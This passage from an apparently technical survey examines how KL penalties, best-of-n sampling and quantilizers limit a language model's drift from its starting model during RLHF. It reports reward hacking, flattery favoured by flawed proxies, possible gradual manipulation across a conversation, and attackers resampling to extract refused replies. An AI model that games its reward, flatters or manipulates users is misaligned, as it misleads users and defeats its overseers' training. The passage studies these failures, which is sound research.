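| Above 10⁴ | 1 in 100 | 150 | 0.22 |
| Above 10⁶ | 1 in 1,000 | 1,500 | 0.034 |
| Above 10⁸ | 1 in 10,000 | 15,000 | 0.0045 |

The gain grows without limit while the drift shrinks toward zero, and the average quality of the replies hardly changes. No value of β prevents this. At a β of 100, the last policy's penalty would be less than half a point, against a gain of 15,000. This happens because the KL divergence depends only on the logarithm of a reply's rarity, weighted by how often the policy writes the reply. If the errors followed a bell curve instead, a drift of 0.034 nats could raise the average reward by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation.

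If the tails are heavy, the sum Z in the formula for the optimal policy is infinite, so no optimum exists and the result depends on how training goes. Adjusting β to hold drift at a target may not help either. *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that, for the same amount of drift, a policy gains more reward by making its rare errors larger than by improving its ordinary replies, so quality would probably be no better than at the start.

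The paper also proves that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then lowering β raises the optimal policy's true quality without limit. For example, if quality and error both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of one point, then at β = 0.5 the optimal policy's proxy reward rises by 4 points, 2 of which are true quality, at a drift of 4 nats. Half of any further gain from lowering β would also be true quality.

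Gao and colleagues' curves turned down all the same. *Catastrophic Goodhart* puts this down to errors that depend on quality, and gives an example of how little dependence it takes. Suppose a proxy is exactly right about very good and very bad replies, and noisy but unbiased about those within one standard deviation of average. Replies with extremely high proxy scores are then almost all middling ones with lucky noise. However strict the selection, their average quality never gets more than one standard deviation above the starting average. (The paper puts the limit at the starting average itself, but the calculation gives one standard deviation above it. Either way, quality stops improving while the proxy keeps rising.)

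To see which case applies in practice, the paper examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 replies written by a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve, as did the smaller model's scores for strings of random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify. The experimenters then used an adversarial search to look for token strings that Starling would overrate. The best one scored only 1.9 points above an average reply. It was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02 points while adding 13 nats of drift.

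These results suggest light tails, but two models are a small sample, and no search can cover the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. Light tails are also not enough to prevent reward hacking. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, the judge could award at most 2 points for correctness, which rules out enormous errors, but a policy trained without the penalty still cheated until its accuracy fell to 1.9%. Capping a reward can cause problems when large values are real. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives the example of a stock-trading agent that would have no reason to care about very large profits or losses if both were capped.

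### A stronger penalty with less variety

If β controls how much of the reference model survives, a higher β should also preserve more of its variety. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter base model, to summarize Reddit posts and then applied PPO with a β of 0.05. GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy's summaries to the SFT model's, both on Reddit posts and on news articles, which neither model had trained on. In instruction-following models trained by another group, RLHF's advantage was largest on the most unfamiliar kind of request, which asked for several connected steps.

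The policy's summaries were much less varied than the SFT model's. Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and found that the policy's used fewer distinct phrases and were closer to one another in meaning. Some of this loss of variety also appeared when they compared summaries of different posts.

They then repeated the training at β values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. Higher values generally lowered the win rate, as expected if the penalty held back improvement, but they also made the summaries less varied. Under the exact solution, variety should have increased, because a strong penalty keeps the policy close to the SFT model, which was more varied. The strongly penalized runs were therefore probably still far from their optimum, so setting a high β does not prove that a policy has stayed close to its reference.

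### Repairing the reward or moving the anchor

A penalty can limit the damage from a flawed reward, but it doesn't correct the reward. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that staying close to a reference model suppresses useful improvement and "hide[s] the deeper question of what objective should be optimized". They instead change the training signal, assuming that the true scores for a prompt's possible replies may differ from the proxy's by up to δ points in total. For each set of scores within that limit, their method compares the policy with the best policy for those scores, and it minimizes the largest shortfall.

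When the proxy scores two replies 2 and 1, the best policy under this rule always writes the higher-scoring reply if δ is 1 or less. At δ = 4, it writes that reply 62.5% of the time, and at δ = 100, 50.5%. As confidence in the proxy falls, the policy moves toward giving all replies equal probability, whereas a KL-penalized policy moves back toward its reference model. Spreading probability evenly over every possible string would produce gibberish. In practice, the algorithm works with replies that the policy samples, and the policy starts from a pretrained model, so pretraining still supplies the candidates even though it does not appear in the objective.

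In the benchmark, the method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. A more pessimistic method, which maximizes the worst reward the policy could turn out to have, reached only 0.79, so distrusting the proxy too much can do more harm than ignoring its flaws.

Others keep the penalty and change what it refers to. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that the penalty increasingly conflicts with PPO's limit on each update as the policy moves away from its start, because only policies close to both the starting model and the current policy remain available. They replace the two restrictions with a single weighted penalty, β times α parts divergence from the starting model and 1 − α parts divergence from the current policy. They show that this equals a penalty against one blended reference,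 proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_t(y)^{1-\alpha}$$

where π₀ is the starting model, π_t the current policy and α a number between 0 and 1. The blend follows the policy as it improves. On an Anthropic dataset of requests for help, a judge model preferred the ordinary PPO policy's replies to the starting model's 81% of the time, and preferred those from two versions of the blended method 88% and 90% of the time. The blended versions also earned more proxy reward at a given drift.

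If the updates converge, so that the current policy equals the optimal one, the blend's final policy is the starting model reweighted by exp(r/(αβ)), the same policy an ordinary penalty of strength αβ would give. As with resets, two methods with the same ideal final policy produced different policies in practice.

### The sweeps compared

β matters only relative to the scale of the rewards, so the β values in the table below are comparable only within a row. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) includes this scale in its definition of penalty strength. Rows that compare zero with one positive value can show that a penalty matters, but not whether quality would change smoothly or abruptly in between. The sharpest failures come from these rows. In experiments that tried many values and also measured drift, quality mostly rose and then fell gradually. The table omits sweeps that measured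 misaligned conduct, which a later section covers.

| Study | Setting | β values | Outcome measured | Shape of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Reddit summaries, reward model | Several, including 0.05, 0.07 and 0.10 | Human preference | Rose, then fell as drift grew |
| Gao and colleagues | Instructions, reward model | Several, including 0 | Gold reward | One smooth hump against drift, whatever the β |
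| Rafailov and colleagues | Reddit summaries, DPO and variants | Seven per method | GPT-4 win rate | Rose, then fell as drift grew |
| Kirk and colleagues | Reddit and news summaries, reward model | 0.01, 0.05, 0.5, 1.0 | GPT-4 win rate and variety | Both generally fell as β rose |
| Shah and colleagues | Mathematics, checked answers | 0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 1 | Stability of training | Erratic, with no steady trend |
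| Ackermann and colleagues | Reddit summaries, reward model | 0.03 to 0.08 | Gold reward | No value matched resets |
| Ackermann and colleagues | Instructions, reward model | 0, and 0.03 to 0.15 | GPT-4.1 Nano win rate | Best penalized run 4 to 9 points above β = 0 |
| Ackermann and colleagues | Mathematics, program | 0 and 0.05 | Accuracy | Penalty neutral or harmful |
| Ackermann and colleagues | Mathematics, judge model | 0 and 0.05 | Accuracy | Collapse at 0 for the larger policy, little difference for the smaller |
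| *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* | Questions about space, checked answers | 0 and small positive values such as 0.0001 | Stability of training | Frequent collapse at 0, none reported with a penalty |

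## Best-of-n sampling as a bounded departure from the starting model

In the sweeps of β, how far a policy moved depended on the training algorithm as well as on the penalty. Best-of-n sampling avoids this problem because it does not train the starting model. It draws n replies from that model and returns the one that scores highest. This changes only the distribution of replies that reach the user, and we can treat that distribution as a policy and calculate its drift. The method needs more compute, since each answer at n = 64 requires generating 64 replies.

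### Deriving the drift

For a given prompt, let u be the share of the starting model's output that scores below a particular reply. A reply with u = 0.9 beats 90% of what the model writes. Assume for now that no two replies have the same score and that each reply is very improbable. Then a single random draw is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1.

The best of n draws has a rank below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives a density of n·uⁿ⁻¹, where a single draw has a density of 1. The best-of-n policy is therefore

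$$\pi_n(y)=n\,u(y)^{\,n-1}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

As in the KL-penalized optimum, the reference model's probability gets a multiplier that depends on the reward. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that multiplier over the replies that best-of-n returns:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln n+(n-1)\int_0^1 n\,u^{n-1}\ln u\;du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The integral equals −1/n, by integration by parts.

The same reasoning gives the chance that a best-of-n reply scores higher on the proxy than one fresh reply from the starting model. The fresh reply is the best of the n + 1 draws with probability 1/(n + 1), so best-of-n wins n/(n + 1) of the time. The last column of the table assumes that the starting model's proxy scores follow a bell curve.

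| n | Drift (nats) | Win rate by the proxy | Gain in proxy reward (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 1.0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 94% | 1.8 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 98.5% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 99.9% | 3.2 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% | 4.3 |

The first two results do not depend on the size of the rewards, because best-of-n uses only their order. Doubling every score changes nothing under best-of-n, but it does change the result under a KL penalty. An experimenter who picks n knows the drift from the starting model in advance.

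### Where the formula overstates the drift

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula log n − (n − 1)/n is only an upper bound on the KL divergence between best-of-n and the starting model, though many papers treat it as exact. Their simplest counterexample is a model that gives one of two answers with equal probability, where the reward prefers the first. Best-of-n returns the first answer with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so its KL divergence approaches but never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats. At n = 60,000, the formula gives 10 nats. It overestimates the divergence because almost all of the 60,000 draws are repeats, which add no new answers to choose from.

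The formula overstates the drift by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely reply. It is accurate to 0.01 nats at n = 16 if no reply has a probability above about 1 in 48,000, and at n = 60,000 if none has a probability above about 1 in 720 billion. Replies of several sentences usually meet both conditions, but short factual answers don't. When Beirami and colleagues asked a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model for the capital of France, the formula already noticeably overstated the drift at n = 20. Published comparisons that rely on the formula therefore make best-of-n look slightly worse per nat than it is.

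In the three-reply example from the section on reweighting, the reference model gives a helpful reply 90% of the time, a flattering one 9.9% and junk 0.1%, with rewards of 1, 2 and 8. Best-of-16 returns the helpful reply 18.5% of the time (when all 16 draws are helpful), flattery 79.9% and junk 1.6%. The drift is 1.42 nats, less than the 1.84 given by the formula. A KL-penalized optimum with the same drift writes junk about 29% of the time and flattery about 15%. The penalized policy writes more junk because junk's score is so high, whereas best-of-n uses only the ranking of the replies. But best-of-n shifts much sooner to a common reply that the proxy slightly overrates.

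### No reply becomes more than n times as likely

A small drift alone does not limit how much likelier a particular reply can become. Best-of-n satisfies a stronger condition, and the proof takes two sentences. The system can return a reply only if at least one of its n draws produced it. Each draw produces it with probability π_ref(y), so the chance that at least one does is at most n times that:

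$$\pi_n(y)\le n\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

The bound holds for any reward, even a proxy that always gives the highest score to the worst reply available. It also holds for any set of replies, such as all those that contain working instructions for a poison.

Suppose the starting model gives a harmful reply once in a million tries, and the proxy mistakenly scores it above everything else. Best-of-n then returns it whenever it appears among the n draws. The chance of that is at most 64 in a million at n = 64, and 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^60,000, or 5.8%, at n = 60,000. If the proxy gave the harmful reply a middling score, best-of-64 would almost never return it, because one of the other 63 draws would nearly always score higher. At n = 64, only replies in the top 6.4% by proxy score become more likely than they were under the starting model.

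In the previous section's heavy-tailed example, a policy with a drift of 0.22 nats made a rare error ten billion times as common. Best-of-2 sampling has a similar drift, about 0.19 nats, but it can at most double the frequency of any output.

Best-of-n sampling has no matching limit on how much it can reduce the probability of a kind of reply. Suppose half of the starting model's replies to a medical question include a warning, and the proxy always scores replies without one slightly higher. Best-of-16 then includes the warning only when all 16 draws do, which happens on average once in 65,536 tries. Sampling this way can therefore almost eliminate a good habit that the model learned from human text, even though every reply still comes from the unchanged model.

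The bound also limits reward hacking. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, let ε be the share of pairs of ordinary replies that the proxy ranks wrongly. Since best-of-n makes no reply more than n times as likely, the share of wrong rankings among the replies it selects is at most nε. They show that, up to constant factors, the shortfall in true win rate against any comparison policy is at most the sum of two terms. The first, nε ln(1/ε), comes from reward hacking and grows with n. The second comes from good replies that are too rare for n draws to find, and it shrinks with n. Together they give the familiar hump, with too little search on one side and too much on the other. The guarantee is weak, though, because if a reward model ranks one pair in ten wrongly, nε reaches 1 at n = 10, and beyond that the bound allows any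 outcome.

Sriraman and Block propose a variant that returns a random reply from the top 1/M of its draws instead of the single best one. With M = 64 and 6,400 draws, it picks at random among the top 100. No reply can become more than 64 times as likely as it was under the starting model, however many replies the system draws.

### Quantilizers

This variant is in effect an older proposal from AI safety research. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called it a quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. She was concerned about agents that maximize an incomplete goal. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that is told to win money on the stock market and disregards whether it causes a crash. A q-quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a human might take, weighted by how likely the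 human is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q.

A quantilizer samples only from the top fraction q of an ordinary distribution of actions, ranked by utility, so each of those actions becomes 1/q times as likely. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the ordinary distribution. If human traders cause a crash once in a million decisions, a 1% quantilizer based on their behavior does so at most once in ten thousand, even if its utility function rewards crashes. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same n-fold limit as best-of-n sampling, though the two reweight actions slightly differently.

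Taylor also showed that no other strategy does better under this kind of limit. The essay *when to use quantilization* explains why. If an agent makes some action much more likely than it was under the ordinary distribution, and the designers' goal omits some harm, all of that harm could come from that action. To guard against every possible omission, the agent must therefore limit the increase for every action, and among agents with the same limit, the quantilizer earns the most utility. A KL penalty sets no such limit, because the multiplier exp(r/β) keeps growing as the reward rises.

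Both methods assume that the starting distribution seldom does serious harm. The essay's justification is that designers may forget to account for some failure in the goal, but they should not forget one that they often commit themselves. For a language model, the hope is that the SFT model rarely does anything terrible. The limit is useless when the starting model misbehaves often. The model in the business-plan example flatters the user 10% of the time, so a limit of ten times its ordinary rate would let it flatter every time. If the proxy scores flattering answers above all others, best-of-16 flatters 81% of the time.

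The limit also weakens with repetition, which may be why Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If a system uses best-of-4 for each of its ten replies in a conversation, the probability of a particular conversation can rise by a factor of 4 at every turn, or about a million in all. The bound then no longer rules out a gradual manipulation that the starting model would carry through once in a million conversations.

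The essay raises another difficulty when an action's hidden consequences can be very good as well as very bad. A quantilizer limits how much more often it does hidden harm than the starting model does, but it may also stop doing hidden good, as with the vanishing medical warning. If both the harm and the good are unbounded, only exact imitation of the starting distribution comes with a guarantee. The essay describes this as the more realistic assumption for a fully autonomous system, and leaves open whether any important task is narrow enough for quantilization to help.

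### Why best-of-n gets more reward per nat

Gao and colleagues found that PPO drifts much further from the starting model than best-of-n does for the same amount of optimization. This is probably in part because all of a network's replies depend on the same weights, so an update that makes one good reply more likely also changes the probabilities of many others, often with no effect on the reward.

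Best-of-n comes close to the highest win rate possible for its KL divergence from the starting model. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) derive the optimal policy in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*. The win rate against the starting model is the average of u, the fraction of the starting model's replies that a given reply beats, so this is the KL-penalized problem with u in place of the reward. The optimal policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each reply by a constant times exp(c·u), where c depends on the permitted divergence. Best-of-n multiplies it by n·uⁿ⁻¹, which equals n·exp((n − 1) ln u). When n is large, nearly all the selected replies have u close to 1, where ln u is approximately u − 1, so the two multipliers are almost the same. The gap in win rate between best-of-n and the optimal policy is largest at n = 2, where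 it is less than one percentage point.

Best-of-n also comes close to the maximum gain in average reward for its drift. If rewards under the starting model follow a bell curve, a policy that drifts as far as best-of-64 can gain at most 2.5 standard deviations, and best-of-64 gains 2.3. Across the values of n in the first table, best-of-n reaches between 91% and 95% of the maximum. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) cites proofs that best-of-n approaches the exact solution of KL-constrained reinforcement learning in the limit.

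These results compare best-of-n with an ideal policy, the exact KL-penalized optimum. At the same drift, that optimum earns at least as much average proxy reward as best-of-n, and in the three-reply example it does so by writing more junk. Best-of-n's advantage is in proxy reward, over the policies that people actually train.

Best-of-n's performance on true quality depends on how quality is measured. Huang and colleagues earlier found it suboptimal for expected true reward. Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is the more natural measure because reward models learn from comparisons. They prove that no method that only samples from the starting model and queries the proxy can improve on best-of-n with a well-chosen n by more than a logarithmic factor.

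The choice between best-of-n and a quantilizer also depends on whether one wants to limit drift or the factor by which any reply's probability can rise. Beirami and colleagues analysed a method that keeps drawing until a reply passes a reward threshold, which produces the same distribution as a quantilizer. Its drift is ln(1/q) and its win rate is 1 − q/2. At the 3.2 nats of best-of-64, it wins 97.9% of the time, compared with 98.5% for best-of-64. But if both methods can make a reply at most 64 times more likely, the quantilizer wins 99.2% of the time, at a drift of 4.2 nats. The quantilizer is therefore the better choice for someone worried mostly about rare disasters, because the factor limits how much more likely those can become.

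### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Generating 64 replies for each answer takes a lot of compute, so developers sometimes train a model to write the winning reply directly. Gui and colleagues generated up to eight replies per prompt from a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model that they had fine-tuned on example answers. They ranked the replies with a reward model and trained on the best and worst of each group.

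Supervised training on the best replies alone barely improved the model. Next they tried an objective like that of IPO, the DPO variant mentioned earlier, which pushes the log-probability ratio of two replies toward a fixed target, here derived from the best-of-n distribution. For n = 8, the best reply's log-probability must rise by about 18 nats relative to the worst's. The model learned faster this way, but training could reach the target by making both replies less likely, as long as it lowered the worse one more. The lost probability tended to go to very long replies.

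Combining the two objectives closed the loophole. On summaries and single-turn dialogue, the combined method, BoNBoN, had higher win rates than DPO or IPO at a given drift from the starting model. To match its win rate, DPO and IPO needed settings that in some cases nearly doubled the average length of replies. The estimated KL divergence reflected these changes in length poorly, which Gui and colleagues see as a drawback of using it as a control. The same reward model ranked the training replies and judged the results, so the experiment shows how well a model can imitate best-of-n, but not whether the imitating model avoids exploiting flaws in the reward model.

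Best-of-n sampling can make a reply at most n times as likely as it was under the starting model, because the unchanged model must first write the reply. A distilled model has new weights, so this limit no longer applies. The very long replies are an example of text becoming more likely even though the training data had not specifically favored it.

Repeating the process weakens the limit even if the model imitates the chosen replies perfectly. The best of four replies, each already the best of four, is the best of 16. Five rounds of best-of-4 amount to best-of-1,024, though each round samples only four replies per prompt. Meta trained Llama 2 further on best-of-n replies, so the repeated version is close to real practice.

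### Best-of-n as evidence

For best-of-n, much of the RLHF conditioning hypothesis is true by construction. The method leaves the network unchanged and uses the reward only to select among its outputs, so it cannot teach the network to plan for reward. When best-of-n improves the replies and nothing else goes wrong, the improvement must come from behaviour the starting model already had. Under the pretraining-prior explanation, the same is true of RLHF as a whole.

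At small n, the weak-optimization explanation predicts the same result. Choosing one of 64 replies conveys at most six bits of information from the proxy to the answer. If a proxy is catastrophically wrong about one reply in a million, a sample of 64 would almost never include such a reply.

A small n makes best-of-n a weak test only for rare replies, however. The 16 draws that raised flattery from 10% to 81% take little compute and are a fairly severe test of whether a proxy overrates something common, so sycophancy under best-of-n (the subject of a later section) is informative even at modest n. Good behaviour at n = 16 is some evidence that the feedback rated ordinary replies correctly.

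Raising n does not separate the two explanations, because it increases both the drift from the starting model and the optimization pressure on the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n law, under which gold reward eventually falls as n grows, rules out the simplest version of the pretraining explanation. The poor replies all came from the unchanged SFT model, so a reply can be bad even though the model could already write it. A defender of the pretraining explanation can answer that a policy which makes some replies thousands of times likelier is no longer close to its prior in any useful sense. Attackers already exploit repeated sampling by drawing replies until a model produces one it would normally refuse to give. If a harmful reply has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in each draw, 1,000 draws will produce it at least once 63% of the time.

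Best-of-n is a useful baseline for reinforcement learning because it shows what selection by a given proxy does to the starting model without changing its weights. If a policy trained with PPO reaches the same proxy score and misbehaves in ways that best-of-n does not, selection among the starting model's ordinary replies can't be the whole cause, and the training process is the most likely other cause. The comparison works only up to the proxy scores that best-of-n can reach, which rise very slowly with n. Going from 1,000 draws to 60,000 adds about one standard deviation.

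## What keeps a model near its start when the penalty is removed

Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the model, but reinforcement learning does, and without a KL penalty it reduced the early GPT-2 policies to gibberish. Many developers now train reasoning and agent models without the penalty (β = 0), and these models still write fluently and solve hard problems. Part of the reason is that gibberish can't earn automatically checked rewards. Several features of training also keep a policy near its starting model, even without a penalty.

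### Recipes that drop the penalty

*DAPO* (2025) describes a variant of GRPO for large-scale training whose objective limits the size of each update and contains no KL term. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for training models to reason at great length, lists the removal of the penalty among DAPO's changes and also removes it. The developers of the open model GLM-5 removed the penalty too, and Lambert quotes their reason as "to accelerate RL improvement". He adds that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. Ackermann and colleagues had counted Kimi K2 among the models that kept the penalty. The two accounts may differ over whether a term that ties the policy to a recent copy of itself counts as a KL penalty.

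Lambert explains the trend by saying that rewards based on checked answers are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. The penalty then has less to prevent, but it still slows learning.

In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models of 2 to 27 billion parameters to carry out command-line tasks. With β at zero, their 9-billion-parameter model improved from 21% to 33% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of difficult command-line tasks, but training runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. Lambert, one of the paper's authors, reports that a small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe has none. He gives no figures for either effect.

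The remedies that Ivison and colleagues kept were storing the network's last layer in a more precise number format, comparing 32 attempts at each task instead of 8, and fixing faults in the software that runs the commands. None of these involved the starting model. Reducing the software faults could turn a collapse at 300 steps into smooth training to 1,000. Lambert thinks that long tasks magnify small mismatches between the copy of the model that generates replies and the copy that training updates. He says instabilities in this project grew once a task took more than ten turns and were absent below five. On this account, drift from the copy that generates replies is a much greater danger than drift from the pretrained model.

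Shah and colleagues saw the same thing in a simpler setting, where the penalty again seems to have helped by steadying training. They let the copy of the model that generates samples lag well behind the copy being trained, as large training runs often do to save time. Training was then unstable at β = 0, and a β of 0.005 steadied it.

Ivison and colleagues also effectively stopped early, by testing each run every 100 steps and reporting the checkpoint that did best on an easier companion benchmark. Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty itself acts like early stopping, so removing the penalty but selecting checkpoints this way may change less than it seems to.

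### The policy starts as a copy

Ivison and colleagues' results show how much the starting model matters even at β = 0. They applied nearly the same recipe to two models of similar size. The older one, Qwen 3 8B, scored 1.1% on a later version of Terminal-Bench, 5.3% after SFT on example solutions, and 6.4% after reinforcement learning. Qwen 3.5 9B went from 20.5% to 29.6% with reinforcement learning alone. Most of the final gap was there before reinforcement learning began, though the comparison isn't exact because the older model had a shorter limit on the length of its replies.

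Starting weights are a weak tie by themselves, though, since the policies that ended in gibberish had also begun as GPT-2.

### Learning from the policy's own replies

In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from replies that it wrote itself. Suppose a program gives one point to each correct reply and nothing to the others. Let S be the set of correct replies and π₀ the starting model. For any policy q that writes only correct replies,

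$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)=\ln\frac{1}{\pi_0(S)}+\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid S)\big)$$

The first term depends only on how often the starting model was right. If it was right 20% of the time, every policy that is always right has drifted at least 1.6 nats. The second term is zero only if the policy keeps the starting model's relative preferences among correct replies. If the policy instead always gives one correct solution that the starting model wrote once in a thousand tries, it earns the same reward but has drifted 6.9 nats.

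Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that reinforcement learning tends toward the nearest of these perfect policies. Training strengthens each correct reply in proportion to how often the policy writes it, so common solutions stay common and rare ones stay rare. They prove that training converges to the perfect policy with the smallest drift, but the proof assumes that the policies the model can represent form a mathematically convenient family, which the paper acknowledges is generally untrue of neural networks. Nearly all of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs on the 1-or-2 task were exceptions in practice, collapsing onto a single number when the nearest perfect policy would have kept both.

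The argument also depends on the reward being pass or fail. Once every sampled attempt at a task passes, the attempts all have the same reward and contribute nothing to the update, so Ivison and colleagues discard them. When they trained on an easier set of tasks, the policy eventually solved so many that each step needed seven times the minimum number of attempts to find enough informative ones. Reward models rarely produce such ties, so training keeps pushing the policy toward the top-scoring reply. Learning from its own samples therefore keeps a policy near its start much better when it is trained on checked answers than when it is trained with a reward model and no penalty.

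### How closely forgetting follows drift

To test their account, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They compared GRPO, with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty, with SFT on correct answers, mostly from stronger models. They ran each method dozens of times with different settings, then tested the models on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, coding, instruction-following and resistance to common misconceptions. GRPO left these older abilities almost unchanged as the new skill improved. SFT damaged them, most sharply in the models trained on mathematics, where even small gains in the new skill came with large losses in the older ones.

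A toy version of the experiment allowed many more runs. A small network learned to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits as even or odd, with any even digit accepted as a correct answer for an even one. The researchers then trained it further on the digits only and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A quadratic curve in KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method, compared with 71% in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noisy estimates.

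They measured this divergence on the new task, averaging over the starting model's answers, which is the reverse of the RLHF penalty's direction. The penalty's direction did nearly as well in the toy network, at 93%. The size of the weight changes did much worse, at 34% to 58% depending on the measure.

Longer training tends to increase both drift and forgetting, so a correlation between them does not prove that one causes the other. A further experiment in the toy network gives stronger evidence that drift causes forgetting. For each picture, the researchers worked out the correct labels that would require the least divergence from the starting network, then trained on those labels with ordinary supervised learning. The network forgot less than it did under reinforcement learning. Language models trained with SimPO, which uses fixed pairs of good and bad answers, forgot about as much as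 those trained with SFT. Models trained only on their own correct answers did about as well as those trained with GRPO. Forgetting depended on whose answers the model learned from, and whether training also pushed down wrong answers made little difference.

This gives the pretraining-prior explanation evidence that a policy can stay near its start at β = 0 and keep its abilities when it does. But the benchmarks measure abilities, and a policy could keep all of them while learning to flatter its users. The language-model runs were also short, with a single pass over the data, and Shenfeld and colleagues note that reinforcement learning on large models takes too much compute to run easily to convergence. Some of the closeness may therefore come from stopping early.

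### A few decisive tokens

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions that other groups had trained on mathematics, one with DAPO and one with a more conservative recipe called SimpleRL. The trained models answered problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and their probabilities at each token were compared with the original model's. The probabilities were nearly identical at more than 83% of tokens for the DAPO model, although it had no KL penalty, and at more than 98% for the SimpleRL model. A model trained with SFT differed from the original at many more tokens.

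The few changed tokens accounted for most of the improvement. The researchers let the original model write and switched to the SimpleRL model only at tokens where the two disagreed strongly. Switching fewer than 40 tokens per reply raised accuracy on the 2024 problems from about 8% to about 25%, which matched the trained model. In the reverse test, fewer than 30 tokens from the original model lowered the trained model's accuracy back to 8%. The DAPO model had improved much more, and its gains took more switches to reproduce or erase. At the tokens that changed, training mostly moved probability among candidates that the original model already favoured.

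This is consistent with RLHF selecting from existing behaviour, and it shows that the selection happens at a small number of points in the text. Sparse changes can still add up to a large drift. In a reply of 1,000 tokens, 17% is 170 tokens, and an average KL of 0.1 nats at each would add up to 17 nats. Raising the success rate on one problem from 8% to 25% needs only about 0.13 nats if the policy changes nothing else. So a policy can look almost identical to its start token by token and still have drifted much further than it needed to for the same reward.

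### Limits on each update

PPO and its relatives compare the policy with the recent copy that generated the replies. They give no further credit for making a token more likely once the ratio of its new probability to its old one passes a cap. If the cap is 1.28, a token that had a probability of 10% earns no more credit beyond 12.8%. The cap resets each round, so a rarer token that hit it ten times in a row would become almost 12 times as likely. This slows the policy's drift from its starting point but doesn't limit the total drift over hundreds of rounds.

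Meng and colleagues' results support the idea that this slowing matters. They examined a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained with DAPO at caps of 1.2 and 1.28. Training with the tighter cap changed fewer tokens and less often overturned choices that the original model had made with high confidence.

Ivison and colleagues used a newer rule, DPPO, which drops a token from the update when its probability under the trained copy differs too much from its probability under the sampling copy. With their threshold of 0.1, a token at 50% could move to 60%, which is less than the 1.28 cap allows, but a token at 0.1% could rise to about 10% before the rule took effect. The rule is meant to keep training stable, and it lets rare tokens move further than a cap on the ratio does.

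### Learning rate, steps and low-rank updates

With AdamW, the usual optimizer, each training step changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at most. Ivison and colleagues used a rate of one millionth for 500 steps, so a typical weight could move by about 0.0005 in total. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a common 16-bit number format can round such small changes away entirely, though training with 32-bit numbers gave the same performance.

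Gao and colleagues found that unpenalized drift grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. For small changes, it should grow the same way with the learning rate, so a run with a tenth of the learning rate would drift about a hundredth as far over the same number of steps. Drift need not keep growing, however. Lambert shows a run that applied GRPO directly to a 7-billion-parameter base model, OLMo-2, at β = 0. Over about a million episodes, the reward kept climbing while the divergence from the reference rose and then fluctuated.

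Some developers also use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to restrict which changes training can make. They freeze the original weights and train a small addition, the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an addition of rank 16 has about 131,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. This limits the kinds of change that training can make but not their size, and a single change can alter many replies. Since the size of weight changes predicted forgetting poorly in the toy network, experimenters who use LoRA should still measure the divergence between the original and trained models' replies.

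### What the penalty costs in exploration

The strongest argument for removing the penalty is that the starting model is sometimes wrong at the tokens that matter. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) taught an 85-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to add numbers of up to seven digits by writing out each step, then used reinforcement learning to extend this to eight digits. Most of the procedure carried over, but the model made errors at a few tokens where it had to handle the extra digit, tending to treat the number as if it were shorter. The starting model was also less certain at these tokens than elsewhere.

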